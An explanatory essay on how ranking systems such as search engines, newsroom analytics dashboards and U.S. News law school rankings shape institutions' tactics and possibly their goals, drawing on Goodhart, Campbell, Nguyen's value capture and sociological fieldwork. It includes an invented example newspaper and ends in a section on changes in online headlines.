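# How ranking algorithms changed what institutions aim for, and whether AI assistants could do the same to people

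## What does it mean for a ranking to change an institution's goals?

A ranking system is any procedure, automated or published, that orders people, organisations or pieces of content and so steers attention, money or status towards some of them. Examples include Google's search results, the feeds of Facebook and YouTube, university league tables, and the citation counts that hiring committees use to compare researchers. Newspapers, universities, scientists and video makers have all changed what they do to place well in such systems. It is harder to tell whether they have also changed what they are trying to achieve. People now take daily advice from AI assistants, which raises the similar question of whether an assistant could change what a person wants as well as what the person does.

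Rankings rarely measure what their users care about. A search engine cannot detect whether an article served the public, so its operators rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as links and clicks. These proxies matter to a newspaper because most people who search for news of a flood open one of the first few results, and advertisers pay to reach those readers. A large part of the newspaper's income then depends on its position in a ranking whose formula it does not control.

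Rank is also relative, so a paper whose work has not changed will fall in the ranking if its competitors learn what the formula favours. In *The Measure Is the Arena*, a conceptual article on how metrics become part of institutions, Voinea (2026) argues that public comparison strengthens the response for this reason, because those being measured try to improve their position as well as their work. Researchers pick journals, topics and collaborators with citations in mind, and machine-learning teams pick datasets with leaderboards in mind. Sociologists use the term "reactivity" for the general tendency of people and organisations to change because someone is measuring them.

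### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known account of how proxies fail comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of the relationships between these measures and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted.

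The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

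Goodhart's account contains two mechanisms, and people usually remember only the first. Those subject to a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the same decade. In Voinea's summary, Campbell's law is that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more likely people are to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. A police force judged by the share of crimes it solves can raise that share by not recording crimes that are hard to solve, which makes the statistic a less reliable guide to policing and makes the policing worse.

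Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe how a measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) likewise describes the failure as optimising a metric until further optimisation is useless or harmful. This can happen without anyone valuing the measure for its own sake. When the money-supply figures stopped predicting inflation, nobody supposed that bankers had come to value a particular money supply in that way. Campbell's law leaves more room for a change in goals, since a distorted process might include distorted aims, but a teacher who drills pupils for a test may despise the test.

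That teacher is a case of strategic adaptation, which means changing what one does to score better while keeping the same goals. Internalisation, by contrast, means coming to treat the measure as one's own standard of success. Voinea argues that Goodhart and Campbell explain the strategic response well but don't address the rest of the problem, which is that over time people may come to understand the original value through the metric that was supposed to represent it.

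### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) gives the fullest definition of a measure taking over in this way. It sets three conditions. First, an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, the agent's surroundings, often an institution, supply an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or put into numbers. Third, that version comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the area concerned, without being modified. An interview about his book *The Score* puts this more briefly as "the simplified version takes over" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

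The definition counts groups as agents, so it can apply to institutions. Nguyen's example is a philosophy department whose members agree that they care most about something vague, like students' curiosity, but whose daily decisions follow whatever clear numbers are available. The definition also covers people who consent, so someone who buys a step counter in order to be motivated by it can still be captured. It excludes someone who takes a value from parents or colleagues and reshapes it to fit their own life, because the value no longer guides them in its original, external form.

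Nguyen also excludes proxies that people keep "under full reflective control". Suppose someone wants to feel well and move easily, and aims for a daily step count because it is simple. After a few months, they use their richer idea of health to judge whether the steps have done them any good, and then keep, change or drop the target. Similarly, an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform can use law school rankings but choose a somewhat lower-ranked school for its better training in activism.

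Most organisations would probably describe their own use of metrics in those terms, which is one reason the question is hard. Nguyen suspects that captured agents often talk as if they were not captured. In "wholesale" capture, people describe their values differently than before. Someone who entered a career for joy, for example, now says it is about money. In "application" capture, people describe their values as they always did but apply them using the metric. An academic still professes to care about truth and understanding, but judges an article's success by its citations and the journal's rank, and writes more articles like the ones that scored well.

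Nguyen offers several reasons why people go from using a number to wanting it. People tend to trust what is easy to grasp, as numbers are. Numbers also make it easier to justify a decision to someone with a different background. And they bring to work the pleasure, familiar from games, of knowing exactly what to aim for and how well one is doing. Voinea adds conditions that should strengthen a metric's effect: a vague underlying value, such as "research quality"; a tight link to money or jobs; and public comparison. A measure may never become a goal where people revise it often, contest it openly or keep it subordinate to qualitative judgement.

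These arguments explain how capture works but do not establish how often it happens. Nguyen treats its frequency as an empirical question, and thinks earlier studies by sociologists, anthropologists and historians have settled that it does happen. But he allows that law school administrators may have faced only "perverse incentives", with their own values unchanged. The definition also gives no threshold for "dominates", which is a matter of degree.

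### Four levels of change in one newsroom

An institution can change how it packages its work, how it allocates its resources, its standards, or its stated purpose. An invented regional newspaper, the Courier, could make all four changes. Its 20 reporters work a total of 700 hours a week, including 200 on court coverage and 40 on explainers, which are short pieces that answer questions people type into a search engine. Advertisers pay the paper £10 per thousand page views.

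Packaging changes first because changing it takes little effort. The web editor changes the headline "Former treasurer jailed" to "Pike fraud trial: how long is the sentence?" and adds the keywords people search for. Views of a typical court report rise from 1,500 to 2,000. The reporter still spends ten hours on the story, and the text under the headline is the same.

Then the editor compares what the articles earn. A court report takes ten hours and earns £20, or £2 an hour. An explainer on when the clocks go back takes four hours, and 20,000 people find it, which earns £200, or £50 an hour. So the editor moves 120 of the 200 weekly court hours to explainers. The Courier now publishes 8 court reports a week instead of 20, and 40 explainers instead of 10. It gains 576,000 views and £5,760 a week, but people in the county learn much less about their courts. The editor's goals may not have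 changed at all, and the extra money may be what allows the Courier to keep publishing the remaining eight court reports.

Standards for quality and hiring change more slowly. The paper's annual prize used to go to the story that had made the most difference, and one year it went to a report with 1,800 views that led to a retrial. Now the judges choose from the ten most-read pieces. The paper hired five of its last six reporters for their record of attracting search traffic. At the morning meeting, people call a court exclusive with 1,500 views a flop, and nobody asks what came of it. Application capture, if it were present, would show in these standards, and the staff could still sincerely say that they believe in holding power to account.

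The last change is to the institution's stated purpose. The Courier used to promise on its website to tell county residents what their courts and councils do in their name. It now promises to be "the county's most-read source of answers".

Institutions need not change in this order. A new owner can rewrite a newspaper's mission statement without reassigning any reporters, and a paper can keep its founding motto long after the newsroom has stopped working by it. The changes that reveal least about goals are also the easiest for outsiders to measure. Anyone with an archive can count keywords in headlines, and staff hours are not much harder to estimate. But to learn what editors praise, and whom they hire and why, a researcher generally has to observe the newsroom or interview people who worked there.

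### Telling a new goal from a new tactic

An institution can change even its mission statement just to please an investor. Three tests help to distinguish internalisation from strategic adaptation, but each can give the wrong result.

One test is whether the change outlasts the incentive. Suppose a charitable trust buys the Courier and funds it with a fixed grant, so page views no longer earn money. An editor who was only adapting to the incentive no longer has a reason to keep those 120 hours on explainers and should move them back. If editors still sort stories by views at the morning meeting a year later, they have come to value views for more than the income they brought.

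This case can help an observer tell an editor who wants money from one who wants views, because the reward disappears while the score stays on the screen. If Google had instead stopped sending readers to explainers, both editors would have dropped them. But the paper might also keep publishing explainers out of inertia, since it has hired people who are good at search and have never covered a trial, and its contacts at the courthouse have retired. The editor may also expect the grant to run out.

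Another test is whether members defend the measure as good in itself. "The clicks pay for the court reporter" is a strategic answer. "If nobody read it, it wasn't journalism" is closer to internalisation, though the view is defensible and a person might have held it before any ranking existed. People also talk up whatever their employer rewards, so they can seem to have internalised a measure when they haven't. Application capture produces the opposite error, because staff go on reciting the old values. Questions about particular cases work better than questions about principles, for example whether the report that led to a retrial and got 1,800 views was a success.

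The most telling test is whether people give up other things they value for a better score that brings no reward. In Nguyen's Fitbit story, two friends on a long-planned European holiday refused to go to the opera because it offered too few steps. His institutional example, taken from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and cared deeply about their position, although it brought no concrete reward. That last claim is open to challenge, because a government that climbs an international table can boast of it at the next election, and a sceptic can usually find some incentive that the researcher missed. The equivalent at the Courier would be an editor who still cuts court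 reports for getting fewer clicks, even from an internal bulletin with no advertising, no outside readers and no effect on anyone's pay.

### Change without a change of mind

All of this assumes that institutions changed their tactics or aims. Selection can also transform a field without anyone thinking differently, because high-ranked institutions survive and newcomers copy them.

In a hypothetical group of 100 local papers, 80 prioritise court reporting and 20 prioritise traffic. No editor changes priorities, but each year 15 per cent of the court-focused papers go out of business, and a new traffic-focused paper replaces each one that closes. After ten years, about 16 court-focused papers remain and 84 prioritise traffic. A researcher who compared front pages from the start and end of the decade might well conclude that journalists had come to value what the search engine ranks highly,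 but the change happened because journalists who held the old values lost their jobs.

Selection also works inside an organisation, where it is harder to distinguish from a change in people's goals. If the Courier's long-serving staff retire and recruits who are good at search replace them, the paper may come to pursue views for their own sake even though nobody on the staff has changed their goals. The institution's goals could fairly be said to have changed, but the case would not be evidence that rankings alter what people want. To tell whether people changed or were replaced, a researcher has to follow the same individuals over time and record who left and who arrived, because before-and-after snapshots of a newsroom or a profession combine both effects.

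## How did published rankings change law schools from the inside?

American law schools are the best-documented case of institutions changing in response to a ranking. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked them every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder began their research early enough to interview deans who had worked without a ranking. They held 135 in-depth interviews with administrators and faculty at more than 50 schools, according to *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006), a companion study that used admissions statistics. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on observation and more than 200 interviews, some with students, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation.

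The sample may be skewed. In a published conversation, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland recalls that several people called the project fantastic but refused to let the researchers study their own school. Those who did talk may have had more to complain about, or less to hide.

### One list for every school

In 2003, 40 per cent of a school's score came from a reputation survey of academics and legal practitioners. Selectivity made up 25 per cent, and half of that came from the median score of new students on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam, which lets them practise law, counted for 20 per cent. The last 15 per cent covered spending, staffing and the library. The magazine gave the top 50 schools individual ranks and sorted the other 130 or so into three tiers.

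*U.S. News* had a near-monopoly on ranking law schools. Business schools have half a dozen prominent rankings, so a school that falls in one can advertise its place in another. Espeland and Sauder argue in *Rating the Rankings* (2009) that this leaves business schools freer than law schools. *U.S. News* also placed every accredited law school on the same scale, so a small school that trained local public defenders competed directly with Yale.

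In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter criticising the ranking, and the organisation that runs the LSAT sent the letter to everyone who registered for the test. Espeland thinks such resistance failed because deans couldn't control where applicants applied. Each applicant had little power, but applicants' choices affected the next ranking.

### Commensuration and self-fulfilling prophecy

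Espeland and Sauder's 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity* identifies two mechanisms through which the ranking changed schools. One is commensuration, or expressing different qualities on a common scale. The 2003 formula gave new students' median LSAT score about six times the weight of graduates' bar exam results. A school that admitted people with weak scores and trained them to pass the bar would lose more on the first measure than it could easily regain on the second. Espeland makes the same point about schools that aimed to serve the public or to admit people from groups the profession had long excluded. Because the magazine applied one formula to every school, pursuing these goals lowered their rank.

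The rankings' weights are arbitrary. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, built a website called The Ranking Game that lets visitors choose their own weights. One sample ranking rewards schools for having a Tibetan restaurant within 600 metres. Even small changes to the weights can reorder the list considerably.

Putting every school on one scale also makes trivial differences look important. Sauder and Lancaster reconstructed the schools' scores for 2000 to 2003 and found that most bunched in the middle, which is where the magazine drew its tier boundaries. In a typical year, about 68 per cent of the schools with individual ranks moved up or down, mostly because of statistical noise.

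The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people make an initially unfounded belief true by acting on it. Two equally good schools may fall on either side of a tier boundary by chance. If strong applicants and employers then avoid the lower one, it will in time become the worse school. An administrator whose school had dropped from the second tier to the third described this as "a vicious cycle" in which students and employers both asked why they should bother with the school.

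Rankings may also influence later rankings through the reputation survey, since academics who know little about a distant school may recall its last rank. The evidence is mixed. A 2001 study by Richard Schmalbeck found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year. Stake and Alexeev, in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* (2015), did find significant effects on the academics and lawyers who answered the survey, particularly for lower-ranked schools. Both results would make sense if respondents had firm views about Harvard but only vague ones about the school ranked 140th.

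### What a fall in rank cost

Sauder and Lancaster used admissions data from 1996 to 2003 to measure how applicants responded to the rankings. They compared each school with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting advantages such as a famous name, and adjusted for school size and national trends. Each place a top-50 school gained brought nearly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or above by 0.13 percentage points, and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. Schools could be slightly choosier, and their acceptance rate fell by 0.2 points.

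Moving one place therefore made little difference to a school with 2,000 applicants, but some schools moved much further. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 ranking. Its applications dropped about 20 per cent, from 1,915 to 1,536, compared with an average drop of 9 per cent for top-tier schools. The number of applicants with scores of 160 or above fell from 614 to 444.

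A larger share of these high scorers among a school's applicants also improved its later rank, by about half a place for each extra percentage point. Together, the two estimates suggest that a fall of ten places would lower that share by roughly 1.3 percentage points, which would lower the school's rank by roughly another 0.6 of a place. This feedback is too weak to cause a downward spiral on its own, though it could keep a school below a tier boundary that it had crossed by chance. The method also cannot exclude every other explanation, since a scandal or a new building might affect both rank and applications.

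Other research suggests that many applicants cared less about the ranking than deans feared. William Henderson and Andrew Morriss studied LSAT scores between 1993 and 2004 in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, and found that students choosing between non-elite schools would accept a lower rank for lower tuition. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) describes an analysis of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, which found that rank mattered mainly at the very top. More recently, Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan compared changes in rank with changes in the next year's class, and Above the Law reported the result under the headline *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024).

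When a school fell in the rankings, trustees and alumni threatened to withhold money, and some deans and administrators lost their jobs, according to an interview with Espeland and Sauder quoted in Above the Law's *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want Al Qaeda To Attack U.S. News* (2016). Deans under that pressure had good reason to try to gain a few places even if applicants barely noticed the difference.

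### Money, work and figures

The 2007 article groups the schools' responses into redistributing resources, redefining work and gaming the figures. Much of the redistributed money went on marketing. Many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures, which they mailed only to staff at other schools, who might fill in the reputation survey. Administrators told Espeland and Sauder they would rather have spent the money on salaries, scholarships or new programmes. Most admitted they seldom read the brochures they received, and one dean put them straight into the recycling.

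Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students whose high test scores would raise the school's median. Admissions officers came under pressure to favour high scorers over candidates with other strengths. The trade publication Higher Ed Dive reports that this emphasis on scores reduced black and Latino enrolment and sent more aid to wealthier white and Asian applicants.

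Rankings led careers office staff to spend less time counselling students and getting to know employers, and more time tracking down every graduate to record who had a job. Some described a conflict of interest when a student received a mediocre offer shortly before the school's employment figures were due. The student might do better to wait, but the school needed to count them as employed.

Gaming means improving the figures in ways that serve little or no educational purpose. Some schools encouraged applications from people they expected to reject, because a lower acceptance rate made the school look more selective. Some temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates. Others moved admitted students with low scores into part-time or night programmes, or kept the first-year class small and took good students from rival schools later. Because the magazine calculated student–faculty ratios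 in the autumn, some schools asked faculty to take their leave in the spring.

### Why schools could not keep the ranking at arm's length

Organisations often protect their main work from outside demands by complying only on paper. A university can publish the strategy that a ministry wants while its lecturers teach as they always have. Sociologists call this decoupling. Law schools might have done the same by making one official responsible for the ranking and telling everyone else to carry on as before.

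In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland ask why law schools failed to do this. They borrow the idea of discipline from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that people under constant observation learn to police themselves. The ranking exposed each school to regular public comparison and defined what a normal or a deficient school looked like. Administrators then began judging their own schools by that standard before anyone else did. One dean said that staff prefaced almost everything with the question "How will this affect our ranking?"

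Disliking the ranking did little to stop administrators from becoming preoccupied with it. Sauder and Espeland argue that anxiety drew them in, and so did the ranking's allure for those who tried to manipulate it. A dean may despise the formula and still enjoy beating it, and some schools celebrated a rise with champagne and bonuses. Resisting the ranking could also draw deans in, because to argue that a fall meant nothing, they had to learn exactly which input had caused it and explain this to alumni, who would then want to know how the school planned to fix it.

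Sauder and Espeland say administrators "internalised" the pressure, but they use the word broadly enough to include people who only police themselves. An administrator who consults the ranking before every decision for fear of the trustees may still think the ranking is nonsense.

### The case for the ranking

Before 1990, applicants relied on acquaintances, advisers and a few guidebooks to choose a law school, a very expensive decision. *U.S. News* complained in its 1990 issue that it was easier to compare compact-disc players than professional schools, and that some educators preferred it that way. Mitchell Berger argued in 2001 that the ranking gave applicants convenient and plausibly accurate information and made schools accountable. One of the few deans who supported the ranking told the researchers that deans used to be able to "pontificate" about their programmes, and that numbers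 made it harder to deceive people.

The accountability argument is a serious one, and some of the new work did help applicants. A careers office that phones every graduate can tell next year's applicants more about their job prospects. But hiring the school's own graduates for a few weeks makes the employment figures less informative, and both practices raise the school's ranking. The argument is strongest for publishing the underlying figures, which a magazine could do without combining them into a single ranking.

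In 1998, the law professor Russell Korobkin argued that the main value of law school rankings was in helping the best students and the best employers find one another, so their accuracy was relatively unimportant. Any list would work for that purpose if everyone used it, which makes the magazine's dominance an advantage. It also means that much of the money schools spent trying to climb the rankings was wasted, because one school could rise only if another fell.

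### Had the schools' goals changed?

The interviews cannot show whether new habits outlast the incentive, because the incentive was in place throughout. Yale and other schools began to withdraw from the ranking only in 2022.

Few administrators defended the ranking as good in itself. "I care about rankings because they hurt us", said one dean, who wanted a higher rank to attract better students. Even the supportive dean said that the school's goals hadn't changed and that it now had metrics for them. Both deans treated the ranking as a means to other goals. People who had come to judge quality by the ranking might well talk this way too, but complaints about particular decisions are stronger evidence of independent judgement. An admissions officer who resents turning down the better candidate for one with a higher score still has their own view of who is better.

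Law schools offer no clear example of sacrifices that brought no reward, since a higher rank nearly always promised applicants, money or job security. Nguyen concedes that administrators may have faced only perverse incentives, and most of what they said fits that explanation. Applicants show stronger signs of internalisation. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, they came to see rankings as expressions of their own abilities. When the researchers asked one law student to define a prestigious school, the student answered, "U.S. News & World Report".

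The interviews support the claim that rankings changed how law schools presented themselves and used their resources, as well as their working standards, including whom they admitted, what they counted as good careers work, and which administrators kept their jobs. They are weaker evidence that rankings changed what schools saw as their purpose. Espeland and Sauder wrote only that rankings "may even challenge" the missions of schools whose aims the ranking formula leaves out.

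Rankings also affected who was chosen to run law schools. In the conversation that Ossandón and colleagues published, Sauder recalled associate deans whose colleagues had been fired over poor numbers, and said that people who were good at managing numbers were taking over such posts. Search committees asked candidates for dean, directly or indirectly, what they would do about the school's rank. Sauder said it was an empirical question whether these newer deans still felt trapped between rank and quality or simply accepted the ranking as part of the job. Espeland suspected that most people in law schools still thought the measures were poor.

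## How did search ranking and audience data enter editors' judgement?

Web editors can watch an article gain and lose readers second by second, whereas law schools learn their rank once a year. Print journalists had only circulation figures, surveys and letters, and took little interest in them because they cared far more about what their colleagues thought. "We really wrote for one another," said the historian Robert Darnton, who worked at the *New York Times* in the 1960s (quoted in Christin, 2014, *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing*).

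Newsrooms now work under two ranking systems. Google orders articles by a formula that editors cannot see. Analytics software counts the readers who come from Google and elsewhere, and ranks stories and sometimes writers by the total. Many newsrooms display these rankings on the wall.

### How newsrooms write for search

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means making a page rank higher in a search engine's unpaid results. It usually starts with keyword research, in which staff use tools such as Google's Keyword Planner to see which phrases people type, how many people type them, and how hard it would be to compete for them.

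*SEO inside Newsrooms* (Giomelakis, Karypidou and Veglis, 2019) describes how newsrooms optimise stories for search engines. Many write two headlines for each story, a short one for the home page and a longer one, with more keywords, for the article page and Google's listings. Writers put the same keywords in the opening paragraphs, along with synonyms and plurals, and add photographs or video. Other staff seek links from outside sites and make the pages load faster. The *Guardian*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Los Angeles Times* have employed SEO specialists, and the BBC trains its journalists in the basics.

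Timing matters too, because interest in a subject can disappear within a day. *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) describes an editor at the blog network Gawker Media who was shocked by how many people read a short post about a television series' upcoming finale. The editor ordered another post for the morning after it aired, telling the writer, "I don't care what you write, but you need to cover it."

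### What 18 journalists said about Google

For *Search in the Newsroom* (2025), Trielli asked American journalists how they dealt with Google's power over their audience. Trielli contacted 361 people and interviewed 18 of them by video call between January and May 2022, before AI-written answers became common in search. Thirteen were reporters and five were editors or producers, and most worked for local newspapers or broadcasters. Trielli sorts their strategies into resistance, relinquishment and renegotiation.

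Journalists who resisted refused to choose or frame serious stories according to traffic. Several rejected clickbait, meaning headlines that exploit curiosity or promise more than the story delivers. One found it "a little distasteful" to pay attention to audience size at all, but called this view old-fashioned because reporters were now supposed to be responsible for a story's success.

Relinquishment meant giving up some editorial control within a limited area. Newsrooms produced separate articles to attract search traffic and usually assigned them to younger or lower-paid staff. Some journalists called this "search work". One interviewee's newsroom had published a list of the ten best fish fries in its city, which the interviewee described as both a deliberate attempt to attract searches and a service to readers. Most newsrooms had at least one person in charge of audience growth, so reporters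 could leave much of the work to someone else.

This is close to the decoupling that law schools failed to achieve. Newspapers may find it easier because Google ranks individual articles, while *U.S. News* gave each school a single score. A newspaper can attract readers with a list of fish fries without changing its court reports. But the separation is incomplete, because publishing software increasingly prompts journalists for a search headline, tags and a social media summary, even if they never think about Google.

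Renegotiation meant redescribing reach as a public service. If journalism doesn't reach people, one reporter said, "it's just being thrown into a vacuum". Others thought SEO required what a good headline needs anyway, such as clarity and directness. Trielli concludes that journalists were adjusting their values from within. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two strategies, partly because journalists wanted to be read long before Google existed. The interviewees also saw themselves as rethinking work they already did, and the idea that they were adopting a new logic is Trielli's.

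Money explains a good deal of what the journalists said. Those in local newsrooms often described SEO as a "lifeline". At a non-profit, traffic mattered because donors asked about it. Interviewees also had little idea what Google rewarded, and some called a story's success "random". So they could hardly adopt Google's formula as their own standard, although they could see the traffic it brought.

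### Life with a dashboard

When Petre studied the analytics company Chartbeat, its clients included 80 per cent of the most-visited American publishers. Its dashboard has a speedometer-like dial that shows how many people are on the site at that moment. It also reports how long people spend reading and how often they return. The company promoted these figures as a way to reward serious journalism, but many journalists ignored them and watched the dial.

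Chartbeat's dial could not show more visitors than a client had paid for. One client told the company that whenever her newsroom neared its limit of 2,000, the staff imagined they might really have 5,000. Chartbeat's employees knew that people enjoyed this "broken" dial, and saw it as part of the product's appeal.

Gawker judged writers' salaries against the traffic they brought in. When Petre did her research there in 2014, one screen ranked the company's most popular posts and another ranked its writers by the visitors they had drawn in the past 30 days. The company expected a writer to cost no more than $20 in salary per 1,000 visitors, and those who cost more for long risked being fired. A writer on $5,000 a month would have needed 250,000 visitors a month. One editor spoke of long, beautiful pieces that drew only 10,000 visitors in a day, enough to cover $200 of salary. The editor wouldn't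 have given them up, but felt pressure to make up the traffic elsewhere. Writers posted as often as they could, which one of them compared to buying more lottery tickets, and repeated whatever had worked before.

Pay can explain all of that, but it explains less well why one editor said of a drop in traffic, "I feel like I'm not good at my job". Another kept screenshots of high visitor counts to look at when strangers were abusive online, as a reminder of being good at the job. Both editors were using traffic to judge themselves. But Gawker attracted competitive people, and those who hated the system were unlikely to stay, so some editors may have been inclined to judge themselves this way before they arrived.

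At the *New York Times*, most reporters could not see traffic figures, and their annual reviews counted front-page stories instead. To get around the restriction, one reporter looked over the shoulder of a web producer who had access, and others used free tools to follow their stories on social media. They had little to gain in pay, so they were clearly interested in the numbers for their own sake, though a reporter can be curious about readership without judging stories by it.

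*Times* editors mostly used metrics to support decisions they had already made. One editor was sending three reporters to cover a World Series game, two for the printed paper and one for the baseball blog. The blog reporter was unhappy with the assignment, so the editor asked an analyst for the blog's past traffic to show the reporter that it would reach more people.

### American editors and French writers

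The sociologist Angèle Christin spent more than 400 hours observing six online publications in the United States and France, and conducted about 100 interviews. Many writers told her they didn't care about page views, yet almost all of them checked whether their articles were in the "top ten" list of most-read articles. Some used tactics to manage the pressure, such as writing one clickbait piece in every five to raise their numbers.

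Her later comparison of an American newsroom and a French one found opposite patterns. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the American editors relied heavily on metrics and often set traffic goals, while their writers paid less attention to the numbers and kept their professional identity separate from them. The French editors worried that chasing traffic could damage journalistic integrity, but their writers followed the figures closely, and some said the figures affected their mood or their decisions about what to report.

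If the French writers cared more about traffic than their editors did, pressure from above cannot fully explain their interest in it. Christin attributes the difference between the two countries to their histories of journalism. American journalism had become more fully professionalised, which would have given writers another standard to judge themselves by. French writers were more likely to criticise the pursuit of clicks while also treating online success as a sign of professional worth. Christin found this conflict most often at ambitious publications with unstable finances.

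The comparison covered only one newsroom from each country, so the contrast could also come from differences between the two companies. Research described by J-Source, a Canadian journalism website, found that people's use of audience data often varied more with their job than with their organisation or location.

### Is popularity now part of what makes something news?

Journalists choose stories partly by news values, such as conflict, recency and closeness to the reader. The media researcher Lisa Merete Kristensen observed a Danish regional newspaper group as it introduced an analytics strategy, and proposed adding "expected reception" to the list. As Trielli summarises it, this covers how editors expect an audience to experience a story, what they expect readers to do with it, and how well they expect algorithms to treat it. On this account, metrics affect a story before anyone has written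 it, because editors are already predicting how it will perform.

That would be a larger change than rewriting a headline, but an editor can still weigh expected traffic only as a way to pay for other work. *Popularity-driven Metrics* (Dodds, de Vreese and colleagues, 2023) draws on several months of observation in two Chilean newsrooms. At the newspaper *La Tercera*, digital journalists followed their articles' rankings on large screens and gloated when they stayed in the top three. Yet some journalists in the study felt conflicted about covering subjects that they expected to be popular but did not consider newsworthy, which shows that their idea of news had not changed even though their coverage had.

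Swedish journalists have lived with metrics for longer, and seem to hold both views. Carina Tenor, a former journalist who interviewed managers and union representatives, told Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news* (2025) that measurement had become a system for managing journalists' performance. Journalists saw high numbers as a sign of skill, but also thought the numbers depended on too many other things to measure quality.

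### The case for audience data

The old indifference to readers had drawbacks. Print journalists often pictured their typical reader as a member of their own family. Petre learned that some *Times* reporters half believed that everyone who bought the paper read their article. Writing for colleagues is not obviously a nobler aim than writing for the public, and a reporter who knows where people stop reading can explain the important part sooner. Trielli also cites research in which journalists used audience data to find groups that their coverage had misrepresented or neglected. Using data this way may help a newsroom pursue its original purpose better.

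Editors can also override audience metrics. When the cardinals elected a new pope in 2013, story-placement software recommended that the *Sun*, a British tabloid, put Katy Perry above him. The paper's digital editor refused, and said such cases came up every day. *Metrics as the new normal* (Tenor, 2023) traces the use of audience figures in Swedish newsrooms from 1995 to 2022, and Trielli cites it as evidence that metrics remain largely under editorial oversight.

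However, Fürst's review of the research, *In the Service of Good Journalism and Audience Interests?* (2020), found that audience metrics had a mainly negative effect on news quality. Oversight is also a weaker safeguard if the editor in charge has come to judge stories by those metrics. Traffic data cannot correct all of an editor's blind spots, because it leaves out people who never visit the site, and they may be the ones the newspaper serves worst.

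### What journalists' accounts can show

Interviews are good evidence of how a newsroom packages its work and uses its staff, because the people interviewed do that work. Trielli did not check their answers against documents or published articles, so the study does not show how much the coverage changed. A single interview is also poor evidence that someone's goals have changed. By 2022, Google had been a major force in news for two decades, so many reporters, unlike the longest-serving law school deans, could not have compared their present values with those they held before the ranking existed.

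Newsroom observation provides some evidence that audience data changed how newsrooms recognise good work, though the changes varied greatly between newsrooms. Gawker tied raises to traffic, editors in several newsrooms considered traffic when deciding promotions, and *Times* editors praised reporters whose stories topped the most-emailed list. Some writers clearly took the numbers personally.

The evidence that newsrooms changed their purpose is much weaker. In *Making Peace with Metrics*, Christin and Petre (2020) re-examined their fieldwork to see how journalists reconciled traffic with their professional values. Some openly described strategic adaptation, defending popular articles as a subsidy for serious ones. Jill Abramson, a former executive editor of the *Times*, used to joke that lighter content paid for the Baghdad bureau. Others described clicks as feedback from a democratic public,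 which comes closer to treating a large audience as good in itself. But senior editors and managers made most of these arguments, often to win over their staff, so the arguments may not reflect what the staff believed.

When managers stopped making such arguments, some journalists rebelled. In 2019, new owners told the sports site Deadspin, formerly part of Gawker, to keep to sport and told editors across the company to quadruple page views. After the owners fired an editor who resisted, Deadspin's entire editorial staff resigned. The dispute was partly about editorial freedom, and the site's articles on other subjects had been popular, so the staff were not simply choosing quality over clicks. Still, they were used to having their work judged partly by traffic, and they quit rather than let it override everything else.

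At a Paris web magazine that Christin and Petre call LaPlace, the editors announced a "battle for the audience" in 2012 and promised each writer a monthly report on their output. The staff replied that they wanted to join the battle, but said being judged by clicks reflected a "loss of identity" for the site. Most of them later left. LaPlace had 15 full-time journalists in 2014 and four in 2018. By then, its parent company was turning the magazine into a section of the company's own website.

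## Do publishers and parties change their output when a feed's ranking changes?

Besides interviewing journalists about how they think about rankings, researchers can use archives to study what journalists published. Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades in *The evolution of online news headlines*. About 9 million came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia. The rest came from a database that has sampled news sites in 20 countries since 2010.

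Headlines grew by roughly a quarter of a word each year. More of them contained a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why", and more were negative in tone. Noun phrases such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers" made up about half of *New York Times* headlines in 2000, but then became less common. The trends were similar at left-wing and right-wing outlets, and at tabloids and more serious papers. They also appeared across the *Times*'s sections, so a change in subject matter cannot explain them.

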